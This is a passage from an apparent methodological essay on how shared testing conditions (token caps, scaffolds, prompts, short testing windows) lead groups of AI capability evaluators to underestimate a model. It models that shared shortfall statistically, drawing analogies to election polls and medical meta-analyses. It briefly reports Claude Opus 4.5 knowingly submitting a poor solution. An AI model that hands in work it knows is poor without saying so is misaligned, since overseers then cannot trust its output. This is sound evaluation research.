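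Evaluators can quickly check whether a larger budget would help by looking at how attempts end. McFadyen and colleagues found that, without feedback, 34% of TerminalBench attempts used the entire extended budget, compared with 8% on SWE-Bench Pro and none on HealthBench. Most of the other attempts ended because the model kept giving the same answer. A larger budget would do little for those attempts unless the scaffold also got the model to try something different.

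A flat curve can therefore mean that a single attempt has stopped improving, while spending the tokens differently would still help. McFadyen and colleagues also compared one long attempt with ten shorter ones with the same total budget. Dividing the budget raised the chance of at least one success from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam and from 50% to 78% on HealthBench. The gain was 3 to 6 points on the other three benchmarks, and three of the newer models did worse on FrontierMath with a divided budget. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) reports a similar limit on open-ended tasks, where long runs improved quickly at first but eventually did worse than independent attempts using the same number of tokens.

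These comparisons also count a success on any of the ten attempts, so the user needs a way to identify the successful attempt. If an actor can do this, evaluators who all rely on single long attempts may miss some capability, even with ample budgets.

### Scaffolds

The best-known scaffold effect is the jump from 5% to 71% for GPT-4 Turbo in Google's 2024 Project Naptime, which Barnett and Thiergart describe. That model is several generations old, so the size of the jump is weak evidence about current models.

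More recently, *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three scaffolds and five models on 139 questions for general-purpose assistants. One scaffold was a standard ReAct loop, another divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater, and the third had the model write a complete plan before carrying it out. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with the planner, actor and rater, a difference of 28 points. Starace, an independent researcher, registered his hypotheses before collecting the data and ran each question three times.

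The 28-point gap is probably larger than the effect of the scaffold's structure alone. Starace excluded attempts that failed because of a software fault in the connection to Anthropic's models, and counting them as failures halves the gap to 14 points. The ReAct scaffold also had no text editor and had a web browser instead of a search tool, so part of the gap may come from the tools. The other two scaffolds had identical tools, and for Opus 4.7 their estimated advantages over ReAct were almost equal. But on the harder questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 86% with the planning scaffold and 75% with the planner, actor and rater, so structure can matter even when the tools are the same.

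Starace had expected stronger models to depend less on the scaffold. Within the Claude family, this held on the easier questions after excluding the faulty attempts. The gap between the best and worst scaffold was 25 points for the small model Haiku 4.5 and 3 points for Opus 4.7, but on the harder questions the gaps were 26 and 28 points. For GPT-5.5, the gap was 4 to 6 points at either level. All five models ran with extended reasoning off, though a motivated actor would probably turn it on. A scaffold with a planning step may help most when the model is not already planning in its own reasoning, so the effect could be smaller in realistic use.

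METR, by contrast, found no clear benefit from commercial coding tools. Claude Code gave Claude Opus 4.5 no advantage, and OpenAI's Codex beat METR's Triframe scaffold for GPT-5 in only 14.5% of the resampled datasets. Neither difference was statistically significant. Earlier trials with Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max also found no major improvement from the commercial tools.

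A likely reason is that companies build these tools for people who check in on the work. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering further help, although no user was present. METR thinks small changes, such as telling the model not to give up early, could make the commercial tools moderately better. METR's results are therefore good evidence that simple scaffolds do not cause a large loss in measured capability on its tasks, but weaker evidence that they do not cause a moderate one.

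In September 2026, a much larger difference appeared on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the model must work out. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI's newest model scored 62.7% in the standard scaffold and 99.9% in another. The standard scaffold lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The other scaffold also keeps the model's reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the model scored 96.7% in the second scaffold with reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than with maximum effort in the standard one.

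OpenAI had made the same claim about an earlier model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) compares the official scaffold with one that kept the model's reasoning and compressed long conversations. With the new settings, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no model on the leaderboard had got past the first. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own test of the later model supports the explanation.

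The large effects on ARC-AGI-3 and METR's null results may be compatible. METR compared several workable ways of organising the same job, whereas the standard ARC-AGI-3 scaffold dropped reasoning that the model would have used later. If that explains the difference, evaluators who share a plain scaffold may underestimate the model only slightly, but those whose shared scaffold withholds something important may all underestimate it badly. The experiments so far don't test this directly, but an analyst can check whether a scaffold discards reasoning or lacks a tool that the stated actor would have.

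Changing the scaffold seems to affect models' absolute scores more than their ranking. Starace cites a 2026 study by Ndzomga, who tested 33 scaffolds on eight benchmarks and found that scores became harder to predict when the scaffold changed, but the ranking stayed stable. A stable ranking is of little help in estimating one model's horizon, because shared testing conditions can lower every model's score without changing the ranking.

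### Prompts and testing time

None of the experiments described here isolates the effect of the prompt. McFadyen and colleagues used the same prompts throughout, and in Starace's comparison the prompts changed along with the scaffold. METR's comparison provides indirect evidence, since Claude Code and Codex have much more elaborate prompts than METR's scaffolds, including instructions to keep to-do lists, and still showed no clear advantage. However, other differences between the tools could have hidden a benefit from the prompts.

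Extra instructions can also hurt performance. In one run that METR describes, Claude Opus 4.5 made a four-step plan in Claude Code, realised at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. METR suspects the model was reluctant to reopen items it had ticked off. Evaluators who share a prompt may therefore share an error, but this evidence doesn't show the error's usual direction or size.

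Limited testing time lowers measured capability mostly by affecting the other testing conditions. One of METR's evaluations takes one to two weeks, although its roughly 1,000 runs could in theory be finished in about a day. The rest of the time goes to preparation, repairs and checks. A team with three days would have to skip some of this work and would have little chance to repeat the test with a larger budget.

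Measuring the effect of testing time would require giving comparable teams the same model for different lengths of time, which none of the studies described here did. The closest evidence is a 2025 study of elicitation effort by Pimpale and colleagues, cited by Starace. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of software engineering tasks, with low effort and 62.2% with high effort. But effort is not the same as time, since a team that already has a good scaffold may achieve in three days what takes another team a month. An analyst who has already allowed for small budgets and untuned scaffolds should be wary of adding a separate loss for a short testing window, because this may count the same loss twice.

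### The effects compared

In the table, "strong" means that more than one organisation has found the effect in a direct test, "moderate" means that a single controlled study has found it, and "weak" means that the evidence is indirect.

| Shared condition | Direction | Measured size | Variation by domain | Variation by model generation | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small token budget | Lowers results when it stops tasks the model could finish | 2.8 doublings of the 80% cyber horizon; 0.3 to 11.9 points on five other benchmarks | Large in cybersecurity and mathematics; close to zero on HealthBench | Newer models usually lose more | Strong in cybersecurity; moderate elsewhere |
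| Single submission | Lowers results, if the actor can tell which answer is right | 6.4 to 17.3 points | Largest on Humanity's Last Exam, smallest on FrontierMath | Newer models lose less on two benchmarks, more on one | Moderate |
| Shared scaffold | Usually lowers results if it withholds tools or earlier reasoning; otherwise unclear | No clear difference in METR's tests; up to 28 points on GAIA and 37 on ARC-AGI-3 | Large | No consistent pattern | Strong that it can matter; weak on the typical size |
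| Shared prompt | Unclear | Not isolated | Unknown | Unknown | Weak |
| Short testing time | Probably lowers results, through the other conditions | Not isolated | Unknown | Unknown | Weak |

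## Why adding evaluators does not remove a shared error

The random-effects model has no term for an error that affects every evaluator alike. To include one, let u be the shared shortfall, measured in doublings of the time horizon. The result of evaluator i is then

yᵢ = θ − u + bᵢ + eᵢ

As before, θ is the true capability, bᵢ is the evaluator-specific error and eᵢ is the sampling error. The shared error u has no subscript because it is the same for every evaluator. A positive u lowers the result.

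When an analyst averages n results, the evaluator-specific errors partly cancel because some are positive and others negative. If these errors are independent, their average has variance τ²/n. The sampling errors cancel in the same way and contribute σ²/n. But the shared error lowers every result by u, so it also lowers the average by u. The average therefore centres on θ − u, however many evaluators there are.

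Another kind of average would not remove the shared error. In a weighted average, the weights add up to one, so the full u remains. If every result falls by one doubling, so do the median and an average that leaves out the highest and lowest results. In general, a shared error passes unchanged through any rule whose output shifts by the same amount as its inputs when they all shift equally (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026, *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*).

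The analyst doesn't know u, and the standard deviation ω expresses that uncertainty. If u is independent of the other errors, the variance of the pooled estimate is

ω² + (τ² + σ²)/n

With σ and τ at 0.5, the second term is 0.5 for one evaluator, 0.083 for six and 0.021 for 24. If ω is also 0.5, the first term, which is the variance floor, is 0.25 in all three cases. With six evaluators, that is three times the second term. *Dealing with Expert Bias in Collective Decision-Making* (2021) describes the floor as a constant loss due to correlation between a group's experts, while the loss from their individual errors shrinks as the group grows.

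The term ω² is in the formula because the analyst is uncertain about the shared shortfall, u, not because u varies between groups of evaluators. If a hundred different groups of six evaluators tested the same model under the same conditions, u would be the same in every group and would add nothing to the scatter of the group averages, whose variance would be only 0.083.

Fortuna and Bertalanič observed a floor of this kind in a setting where they knew the right answers. They had each of 15 language models answer each of 529 estimation questions about 350 times. Averaging 30 answers from the same model reduced the error by a median of 1.7%. If the answers to each question had been unbiased and independent, the error would have fallen by 74 to 79%. Instead, the answers scattered independently around a wrong value. Averaging different models didn't remove the overall bias either, because the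 models mostly erred in the same direction. The percentages describe answers from AI models and can't be transferred to organisations that test AI models, but the arithmetic is the same.

### How many independent evaluators a group is worth

Until someone finds out what u is, the evaluators' errors are correlated. Learning that one evaluator's estimate was far too low would be a reason to suspect a large u, and so to expect the other estimates to be too low as well. The correlation between any two evaluators' errors is the shared part of the variance divided by the whole:

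ρ = ω²/(ω² + τ² + σ²)

Dividing the variance of a single evaluator's error by the variance of the average gives the effective number of evaluators, meaning the number with independent errors, each as uncertain as one of the actual ones, that would give the same precision:

effective number = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

As n grows, this number approaches 1/ρ and never exceeds it.

The formula comes from Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*. According to Broomell and Budescu (2009), in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, Clemen and Winkler calculated how many independent experts would leave a decision maker with the same uncertainty as several equally correlated experts. Clemen and Winkler called the resulting upper limits on precision "remarkably low". Winkler (1981), in *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources*,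 had already built dependence into a method for combining experts' forecasts and found the combined forecast quite sensitive to it. He attributed the dependence to common training, common data and similar statistical tools. Evaluators who use one toolkit on one version of a model are in a similar position.

The table applies the formula with σ and τ at 0.5. The values of ω are illustrations.

| ω (doublings) | ρ | Effective number, 6 evaluators | Effective number, 24 evaluators | Limit |
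|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 5.5 | 16.5 | 51 |
| 0.25 | 0.11 | 3.9 | 6.8 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 2.3 | 2.8 | 3 |
| 1.0 | 0.67 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

With ω at 0.5, going from six evaluators to 24 adds the equivalent of half an evaluator. Each of the 18 new organisations would do a full evaluation, but nearly all of that work would reduce errors that were no longer the main problem.

Correlations of this size do occur. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) studied language models that judge which of two answers is better, using 1,133 pairs with trusted labels to identify the judges' errors. Ten judges, made from five small models with two prompts each, had an average error correlation of 0.21 and an effective number of 3.5 independent judges. Three leading models from different companies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were far more accurate, but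 on a smaller set of pairs their errors correlated at 0.56, giving an effective number of 1.4.

Neither better judges nor judges from different companies were more independent. Adding five of the weaker judges to a group of six leading models doubled the effective number of independent judges, from 1.9 to 3.8, because the two kinds made different mistakes. The larger group was still slightly less accurate by majority vote than the three leading models from different companies. The effective number measures how much precision remains after accounting for correlation, and adding worse judges can raise it.

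Another limitation is that the number measures only the uncertainty in a pooled capability estimate, so it leaves out any shortfall whose size the analyst knows. If u were known to be exactly one doubling, ω would be zero and six evaluators would count as six, but their average would still be half the true horizon until someone corrected it.

### An estimate that is too low and an interval that is too narrow

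Suppose the shared shortfall in the invented example is one doubling, so the six evaluators' average is 2 hours but the model's true horizon is 4 hours. The ordinary random-effects interval ends just below 3 hours, so it doesn't contain the true value.

This result is typical. With six evaluators, the standard error is 0.29 doublings, so the 95% interval extends 0.57 doublings either side of the average. The average is expected to fall one doubling below the truth, so the interval reaches the truth only if the remaining errors push the average up by at least 0.43 doublings, or 1.5 standard errors. This happens about 7% of the time. The next table gives the share of nominal 95% intervals that contain the true value when the analyst ignores u, again with σ and τ both known and equal to 0.5.

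| True shared shortfall | 1 evaluator | 6 evaluators | 24 evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Half a doubling | 89% | 59% | 7% |
| One doubling | 71% | 7% | Practically 0% |
| Two doublings | 19% | Practically 0% | Practically 0% |

The estimate gets slightly more accurate as evaluators are added. With a shortfall of one doubling, its typical error (the root mean square) falls from 1.22 doublings with one evaluator to 1.04 with six and 1.01 with 24. But the share of intervals that contain the true value falls from 71% to almost zero. A single evaluator's interval often includes the true value because it is wide, and adding evaluators narrows the interval around the wrong value.

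The low estimate and the narrow interval need different corrections. Adding the expected shortfall to the average corrects the estimate, but an analyst who adds exactly one doubling and keeps the old interval treats the shared shortfall, u, as precisely known. Widening the interval without moving it accounts for the uncertainty but leaves the best guess too low. If the evaluators' shared conditions probably lower results by an amount that nobody has measured well, the analyst needs both corrections.

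Two studies in other fields found false precision. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew panels of 100 answer pairs from one group of tasks and tested whether the judges preferred one set of answers. The test found a significant preference in 79% of the panels when it treated all the judges' votes as independent, but in only 52% when it counted each pair once. In cancer research, laboratories sometimes fill gaps in their datasets by copying measurements from one another. In *The impact of violating the independence assumption in meta-analysis on biomarker discovery*, Abbas-Aghababazadeh, Xu and Haibe-Kains (2023) simulated studies whose results depended on one another and found that the intervals from ordinary pooling contained the true value less often as the number of such studies rose.

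### Why agreement is no safeguard

An analyst who worries about bias will usually check whether the evaluators disagree. The standard tool is Cochran's Q, which divides each result's squared distance from the pooled value by that result's sampling variance and sums the quotients. If the n results differ only by chance, Q should be about n − 1. Two other common statistics build on Q. The DerSimonian–Laird estimate of τ² converts the excess of Q over n − 1 into a variance, and I² is the share of the total variance that chance does not explain.

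For the six invented evaluators, Q is about 10, compared with an expected value of 5. The estimate of τ is 0.5 doublings and I² is 50%. If all six had used ample token budgets and each result had been one doubling higher, the pooled value would also have been one doubling higher, and every result would have been as far from it as before. Q, τ and I² would be the same whether the shortfall was one doubling or three, because they depend only on differences between evaluators, which u does not affect.

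Close agreement among evaluators can make the pooled interval less likely to contain the truth. If the six results had differed by no more than chance would explain, the estimate of τ would be zero and the standard error would shrink from 0.29 to 0.20. With a shared shortfall of one doubling and no evaluator-specific errors, the 95% interval would then contain the truth about 0.2% of the time. A shared token cap could produce this agreement by itself. If every attempt at a long task ends at one million tokens, a better scaffold has less room to raise the result, and evaluators of unequal skill get similar results.

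Q can reveal one kind of dependence. Six results with a sampling error of 0.5 doublings each should scatter by about that much. If they all fell between 1 hour 54 minutes and 2 hours 6 minutes, Q would be close to zero, and the agreement would be too close for independent samples. The evaluators might have used the same tasks, or one might have relied on another's scores. The analyst should then look for shared data, but a normal Q is no evidence against a shared shortfall.

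The random-effects average is right only if overestimates and underestimates balance. *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses* (Deeks, Higgins and colleagues, 2026), a chapter of the standard handbook for reviews of medical trials, calls this unlikely when flaws in the studies cause the differences between them. The chapter recommends reporting a prediction interval, the range of results to expect from a further, similar study. For AI evaluators, this interval would show where the next result from an evaluator with the same token cap is likely to fall. If the evaluators disagree, the prediction interval is wider than the interval for the average, but both are centred on θ − u. The prediction interval narrows when the evaluators agree.

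Agreement among evaluators is good evidence when their errors are independent. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulates advisers who each answer a question correctly 70% of the time. If 14 of them err independently, all 14 are wrong about once in twenty million questions. If the simulation's underlying variables have a correlation of 0.2, all 14 are wrong about once in 2,000 questions, and with a correlation of 0.5, about once in 66. Someone who sees only the 14 matching answers cannot tell whether they are all right or all wrong.

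Discussing results before publication may bring evaluators into agreement without correcting a shared error. Fortuna and Bertalanič let teams of language models read one another's answers and revise their own over three rounds. The spread of answers within teams fell by 93%, while the error that each model made consistently on a question fell by about 1%. Human evaluators risk the same outcome if they exchange only their estimates. Exchanging scaffolds and rerunning the tests could work better, because it changes the conditions that caused the error.

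### The evaluator whose result is higher than the rest

A hierarchical model usually moves an extreme result towards the group average, on the assumption that the result is partly due to chance. Statisticians call this shrinkage. With σ and τ both at 0.5, the model takes the midpoint between the evaluator's own result and the pooled value. Evaluator F reported 3 hours 52 minutes, and shrinkage reduces this to 2 hours 47 minutes.

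If the true horizon is 4 hours, F was almost exactly right, and the correction made its result worse because the average used as the reference point was half the true value. Some analysts go further and exclude outliers. Excluding F would remove the most accurate result and lower the pooled estimate from 2 hours to 1 hour 45 minutes, increasing the error.

Shrinkage works well when errors are as likely to be positive as negative, because a result far above the average is then probably too high. Under-elicitation makes errors asymmetric, because a model can fail at a task it is able to do, while a genuine success proves the ability. A high result may therefore come from the one evaluator that got the model to perform.

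Discarding the other five and believing F would be just as wrong. In a group of six with these errors, the highest result should exceed the average by about 0.9 doublings through chance and ordinary differences between evaluators. F's exceeds it by 0.95, so the number alone is not evidence of better elicitation. The test conditions are more informative. F had the longest testing window, wrote its own prompt and was the only evaluator to allow three submissions. An analyst should ask F for its transcripts, check the successes for reward hacks and find out whether they depended on the extra submissions. If they did, and the stated actor could also check answers and try again, F's result is some evidence of how far the others fell short.

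### Election polls

Election polling lets us measure how large a shared error has been in practice, because many organisations estimate the same quantity and the true value later becomes known. *Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls* (Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues, 2018) compared 4,221 polls with the results of 608 state-level races for president, senator and governor in the United States between 1998 and 2014. All the polls came from the last three weeks of the campaigns, when errors were no longer falling much as election day approached, so late changes of mind were probably not the main cause of error.

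The polls' typical (root-mean-square) error was about 3.5 percentage points. Most published margins of error imply about half that, because they account only for random sampling error. The 95% intervals calculated this way contained the election result for 73% of Senate polls, 74% of polls for governor and 88% of presidential polls.

To test whether these figures came from polls that were noisy but unbiased, a problem averaging would have solved, the researchers fitted a model with one error term shared by all polls of a race and another for the remaining scatter. The average size of the shared error was 2.1 points in Senate races, 2.3 in races for governor and 1.2 in presidential races. When they fitted the same model to simulated polls with no shared error, they got only about 0.2 points, so the method alone does not explain the effect.

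Each race had about seven polls, close to the number of evaluators in the invented example. If chance were the only source of error, an average of seven Senate polls would typically miss by about 0.8 points. The common error alone averaged more than twice that. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues note that it "persists unchanged" however many polls an analyst averages.

The proposed explanations for shared polling errors resemble the conditions that AI evaluators share. Pollsters have trouble reaching the same groups of people, use similar rules to guess who will vote, and correct for missing answers with similar methods. An unexpected turnout then affects all their polls in the same direction. Within a state, the error that polls shared for one office also correlated at 0.39 to 0.50 with the error they shared for another. Evaluators could similarly underestimate both an AI model's hacking and its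 software engineering abilities if they use the same scaffold and budget to test both.

Pollsters can correct a consistent lean more easily than AI evaluators because every election gives them a result to check against. The polls leaned towards neither party on average across the elections, which Shirani-Mehr and colleagues attribute to pollsters' strong motivation to notice and correct such a lean. Pollsters could also use the average error of past elections to widen their margins of error, as the researchers recommend. An AI evaluator seldom learns a model's true capability at a given level of effort, so a consistent lean towards low results can last much longer.

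The polling figures don't show how large the error in AI evaluations is. Even within polling, the two-to-one ratio of actual to stated error only summarizes these data. In the comments on *Survey Statistics*, a 2026 blog post about the study, a reader objected that bias doesn't usually grow or shrink with the stated margin, and the study's co-author Andrew Gelman agreed that treating the ratio as a general rule would be a mistake. Doubling every interval in an AI evaluation would be the same mistake, because the doubled interval would keep narrowing as evaluators were added while the shared error stayed the same.

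### When ordinary pooling is enough

An average of six evaluators is still better than one evaluator's result. Averaging reduces the variance due to σ and τ from 0.5 to 0.083, and the evaluators' disagreement gives an estimate of τ. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues also think combining polls is generally sensible, provided that people remember the shared error.

For some estimates, the shared error is also too small to matter. The variance floor equals the rest of the variance when the number of evaluators is (τ² + σ²)/ω². With σ and τ at 0.5, that is 50 evaluators if ω is 0.1, eight if ω is 0.25 and two if ω is 0.5. In a much smaller group, most of the uncertainty comes from errors that averaging can reduce, so another evaluator of the same kind is worth having. With six evaluators and an ω of 0.1, leaving out the floor changes the standard error only from 0.31 to 0.29.

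Even when ω is small, the expected shortfall must also be small, or the analyst must have corrected for it. A shortfall of a tenth of a doubling, about 7% of the horizon, would reduce the coverage of the six evaluators' interval from 95% to 94%, which would affect few decisions. A shortfall of half a doubling would reduce coverage to 59%.

Even a large underestimate may be harmless if the decision depends on a much higher level of capability. Suppose a developer must add safeguards once a model's 80% horizon reaches 40 hours. The pooled estimate is 2 hours, so it would have to be 4.3 doublings too low for the model to have reached the threshold. The largest token-budget effect the AI Security Institute measured on its hacking tasks was 2.8 doublings, and an error of that size would put the horizon at about 14 hours. If the threshold were 4 hours, an error of one doubling would change the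 decision.

To justify ordinary pooling, an analyst therefore needs evidence about the conditions the evaluators share. METR found that a fourfold increase in the token cap barely changed the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, which is evidence about only one such condition, for that model and those tasks. All six invented evaluators also lacked access to fine-tune the model, and a test with a larger token budget would not measure how much that lowered their results.

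## Writing the shared shortfall into a hierarchical model

A single shared error, u, covers only what all the evaluators have in common. In real groups, some evaluators also share conditions that others don't. In the invented example, all six evaluators share the token cap, but only some share a scaffold or a prompt. To model this partial overlap, an analyst needs a separate term for each testing condition.

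### One label per study

A model with such terms already exists in the literature on pooling scientific studies. Mikhaeil, Green and Blei (2025), in *The Sequential Nature of Science*, wanted to measure how much each new study changes what a field believes. Their labelled random-effects model attaches a label to every study, naming its method, and gives each method a bias of its own:

yᵢ = θ + γ + bᵢ + eᵢ

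Here γ is the bias of the method used in study i, so studies with the same method label have the same γ. The prior for γ is normal with mean zero and standard deviation κ. The analyst sets κ larger for methods they distrust more, so studies that used a doubtful method stay in the analysis but count for less.

To test the labels' effect, Mikhaeil and colleagues simulated 30 studies of one quantity, the first ten using a biased method and the other 20 a better one. They set κ to 1 for the biased method and 0.0001 for the better one. The estimate stayed very uncertain through the first ten studies, even though their results agreed closely. At the eleventh study, the estimate moved towards the truth and its uncertainty fell sharply. Ten evaluators sharing the same token cap, followed by an eleventh with an ample budget, would produce the same pattern if the analyst distrusted results obtained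 under the cap.

The pattern depends on κ, which is set by judgement. Mikhaeil and colleagues also applied the model to early research on minimum wages, including Card and Krueger's 1994 comparison of neighbouring counties in New Jersey and Pennsylvania. An ordinary random-effects analysis gave that study 15% of the weight, the second smallest share in the set. The labelled model made it highly influential, but only because the researchers had set κ at 0.05 for its design and 0.3 for the older designs. When they raised the 0.05, the study's influence shrank. An analyst who labels one evaluator's scaffold as trustworthy will likewise get an estimate close to that evaluator's result, so the estimate is not evidence that the scaffold was good.

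### Several labels at once

An evaluator has a scaffold, a budget, a prompt and a testing window all at the same time, so one label is not enough. Medical statisticians have the same problem with trials that are flawed in more than one way. In the models that Rhodes, Mawdsley and colleagues (2017), in *Label-invariant models for the analysis of meta-epidemiological data*, describe, each flaw adds its own bias, and a trial with two flaws carries the sum. For evaluators, this gives

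yᵢ = θ − u_scaffold − u_budget − u_prompt − u_time + bᵢ + eᵢ

Each u takes the value for evaluator i's condition, so A, C, D and F share one value of u_scaffold, and B and E share another. The u terms have minus signs because the analyst expects these conditions to lower results, so a positive u is a loss. The analyst's uncertainty about each term has its own standard deviation, such as ω_scaffold or ω_budget.

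The analyst could add more terms. For example, none of the six evaluators could fine-tune the model, which may have lowered all their results. But the token budget and the lack of fine-tuning affect exactly the same evaluators, so the results depend only on the sum of the two losses, and the analyst can merge them into one term. The shared shortfall u is the sum of all the terms common to every evaluator. If those terms are independent, ω² is the sum of their variances.

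The labels determine which evaluators' errors move together. Take A and F, who both use the simple loop, and B, who uses the planner with raters. All three stop at one million tokens. Leaving out prompts and testing windows, the covariance matrix of their errors is:

| | A | F | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | ω_scaffold² + ω_budget² + τ² + σ² | ω_scaffold² + ω_budget² | ω_budget² |
| F | ω_scaffold² + ω_budget² | ω_scaffold² + ω_budget² + τ² + σ² | ω_budget² |
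| B | ω_budget² | ω_budget² | ω_scaffold² + ω_budget² + τ² + σ² |

The budget contributes to all nine entries of the covariance matrix because all three evaluators share it. A and F also share a scaffold, which contributes to their diagonal entries and to the two entries that link them. B uses a different scaffold, and the analyst's uncertainty about how much it lowers B's score contributes only to B's diagonal entry. The evaluator-specific and sampling variances, τ² and σ², stay on the diagonal. If A and F had also used the same tasks, part of σ² would also appear in the entries that link them.

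If all four standard deviations are set to 0.5 for illustration, every diagonal entry is 1.0, the covariance between A and F is 0.5, and the covariance of either with B is 0.25. The most precise weighted average gives A and F 30% of the weight each and B 40%. B gets more weight, though its result is no more accurate than the others, because it is the only one from its scaffold, while A and F partly repeat each other.

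This version of the matrix treats the two scaffolds' shortfalls as independent. But if the simple loop and the planner both lack a tool that the stated actor would have, they share some of the shortfall. The missing tool should then have its own label, which would add to every entry, as the budget does.

### Two explanations of the same results

After fitting this model, the analyst gets an estimate for every term, including u_budget. It would be a mistake to read that estimate as a measurement of what the token cap costs. Consider two explanations of the six invented results, in log2 hours:

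| | Explanation 1 | Explanation 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True horizon, θ | 1.0 (2 hours) | 3.0 (8 hours) |
| Loss from the token budget | 0 | 1.5 |
| Loss from the simple loop | 0 | 0.5 |
| Loss from the planner with raters | 0 | 0.5 |
| Expected result for A, C, D and F | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Expected result for B and E | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The errors bᵢ and eᵢ have the same distributions in both columns, so every possible set of results has the same probability under both explanations. An analyst who considered the first explanation three times as likely as the second before seeing any results should still do so afterwards. Adding six hundred more evaluators with the same cap and scaffolds would not change that.

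In statistical terms, θ and the shared shortfall are not separately identified. Mikhaeil and colleagues, citing work by Gustafson and by Gerber, Green and Kaplan, make the same point about the average bias of any collection of studies. They conclude that pooling is impossible without prior assumptions about bias, and they recommend a sensitivity analysis, which means repeating the calculation under different assumptions and reporting how the answer changes.

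With a prior on θ, the model can estimate the shared shortfall u, but the priors determine how it divides any surprise between the two. Suppose the trend in earlier models suggests a horizon of 4 hours, or 2.0 in log2 hours, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the analyst expects a shared shortfall of 0.5, also with a standard deviation of 0.5. The six results should then average about 1.5, but they average 1.0. The fitted model shifts both estimates equally, lowering θ to 1.79 and raising u to 0.71, because the two priors have equal standard deviations. With an unlimited number of evaluators, the figures would become 1.75 and 0.75, and nearly all the remaining uncertainty would be about how to divide the surprise.

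Differences between labels are easier to estimate because they show up in the results. If B and E had averaged a doubling more than the other four, both explanations in the table would fit worse than one in which the simple loop loses a doubling more than the planner. The estimate would be informative but rough, since the difference between the two groups has a standard error of at least 0.61 doublings. It would be more informative if the analyst also assumed that no scaffold has a negative shortfall, because a simple loop that loses a doubling more than the planner must then lose at least a doubling in total.

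Estimating a difference also requires that the labels do not always occur together. In the invented table, B and E use the planner and their own prompts, while A, C and (by assumption) D use the simple loop with the default prompt. Only F combines the simple loop with its own prompt, so separating the effect of the default prompt from that of the scaffold depends on F. F is also the only evaluator to allow three submissions, so a high result from F could be due to its prompt, the extra submissions, or F's own error. Without F, the analyst could estimate only the combined effect of scaffold and prompt.

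Rhodes and colleagues made this kind of comparison with far more data. Across 2,091 trials from 179 meta-analyses, they found that trials with fewer than 100 participants exaggerated treatment effects by an average of 15% relative to larger trials. They note that their bias terms can be read simply as differences. Labelling the large trials as the biased ones would have changed the estimate's sign and fitted the data just as well, so the 15% is not evidence that the larger trials were right.

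Researchers need a benchmark to estimate the bias itself. In *Absolute and Relative Bias in Eight Common Observational Study Designs*, Zurovac, Cook and colleagues (2021) collected 39 studies that each compared a non-randomised estimate of a social programme's effect with the result of a randomised trial. Because the trial results were right on average, the researchers could estimate the overall bias and how much each design feature contributed to it. For AI evaluators, the closest equivalent to the randomised trial is a test of the same model at the full stated level of effort. Six evaluators with a one-million-token cap do not provide that test.

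Zurovac and colleagues also let the design features interact, because a feature may matter less when another is already present. Scaffolds and budgets could interact too, since a token cap probably reduces the planner's performance more than the simple loop's. But all six invented evaluators have the same cap, so the analyst cannot distinguish an interaction from a plain scaffold effect. The extra loss for B and E would end up in u_scaffold, which does no harm unless the analyst applies the estimate to evaluators with a different cap.

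### Which scale to subtract on

The equation subtracts each u from a logarithm, so the loss in hours is proportional. A loss of one doubling turns 8 hours into 4 and 30 minutes into 15. Subtracting a fixed number of hours would make little sense, because taking an hour off a 30-minute horizon would make it negative.

Many evaluators report success rates instead of horizons. The usual scale for these is the logit, which converts a success rate p to the logarithm of p/(1 − p). A shortfall of 1 on this scale lowers a success rate of 50% to 27%, 90% to 77%, and 5% to 2%. The result always stays between 0 and 100%, and the same shortfall removes the most percentage points in the middle of the range. This matches the intuition that a poor scaffold matters little on tasks the model nearly always solves or nearly always fails.

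METR's curve connects the two scales by relating the logit of the success rate to the logarithm of task length. In Kwa and colleagues' data, the 50% horizon is four to six times as long as the 80% horizon, so the success rate falls by about 0.5 to 0.7 logits each time the task length doubles. Halving the horizon is therefore equivalent to subtracting 0.5 to 0.7 logits on every task, so an analyst can combine evaluators who report horizons with evaluators who report success rates.

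The conversion works only if the shared condition shifts the whole curve. A missing tool might do that, but a token cap mostly affects long tasks, so it makes the curve steeper as well as shifting it. For token budgets, the analyst should keep using horizons or model the cap directly.

A shared condition may also change how much the evaluators disagree. Welton and colleagues' common model of flawed medical trials gives each flawed trial a random extra bias, so it assumes that flawed trials vary at least as much as sound ones. Rhodes and colleagues replaced this with a multiplier that can be above or below one. In their data, the variance among small trials was 88% greater than among large ones. A tight token cap might instead reduce the variance among evaluators. An analyst could allow for this by giving the capped evaluators their own, smaller τ. But six evaluators are too few to estimate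 it, and the choice of variance model made little difference to the average bias in the medical data, so most analysts can leave out the separate τ.

### An error that points one way

Under-elicitation by definition lowers results, so a bell-shaped prior centred on zero is a strange choice for it. Such a prior puts half its probability on shared conditions that improve results.

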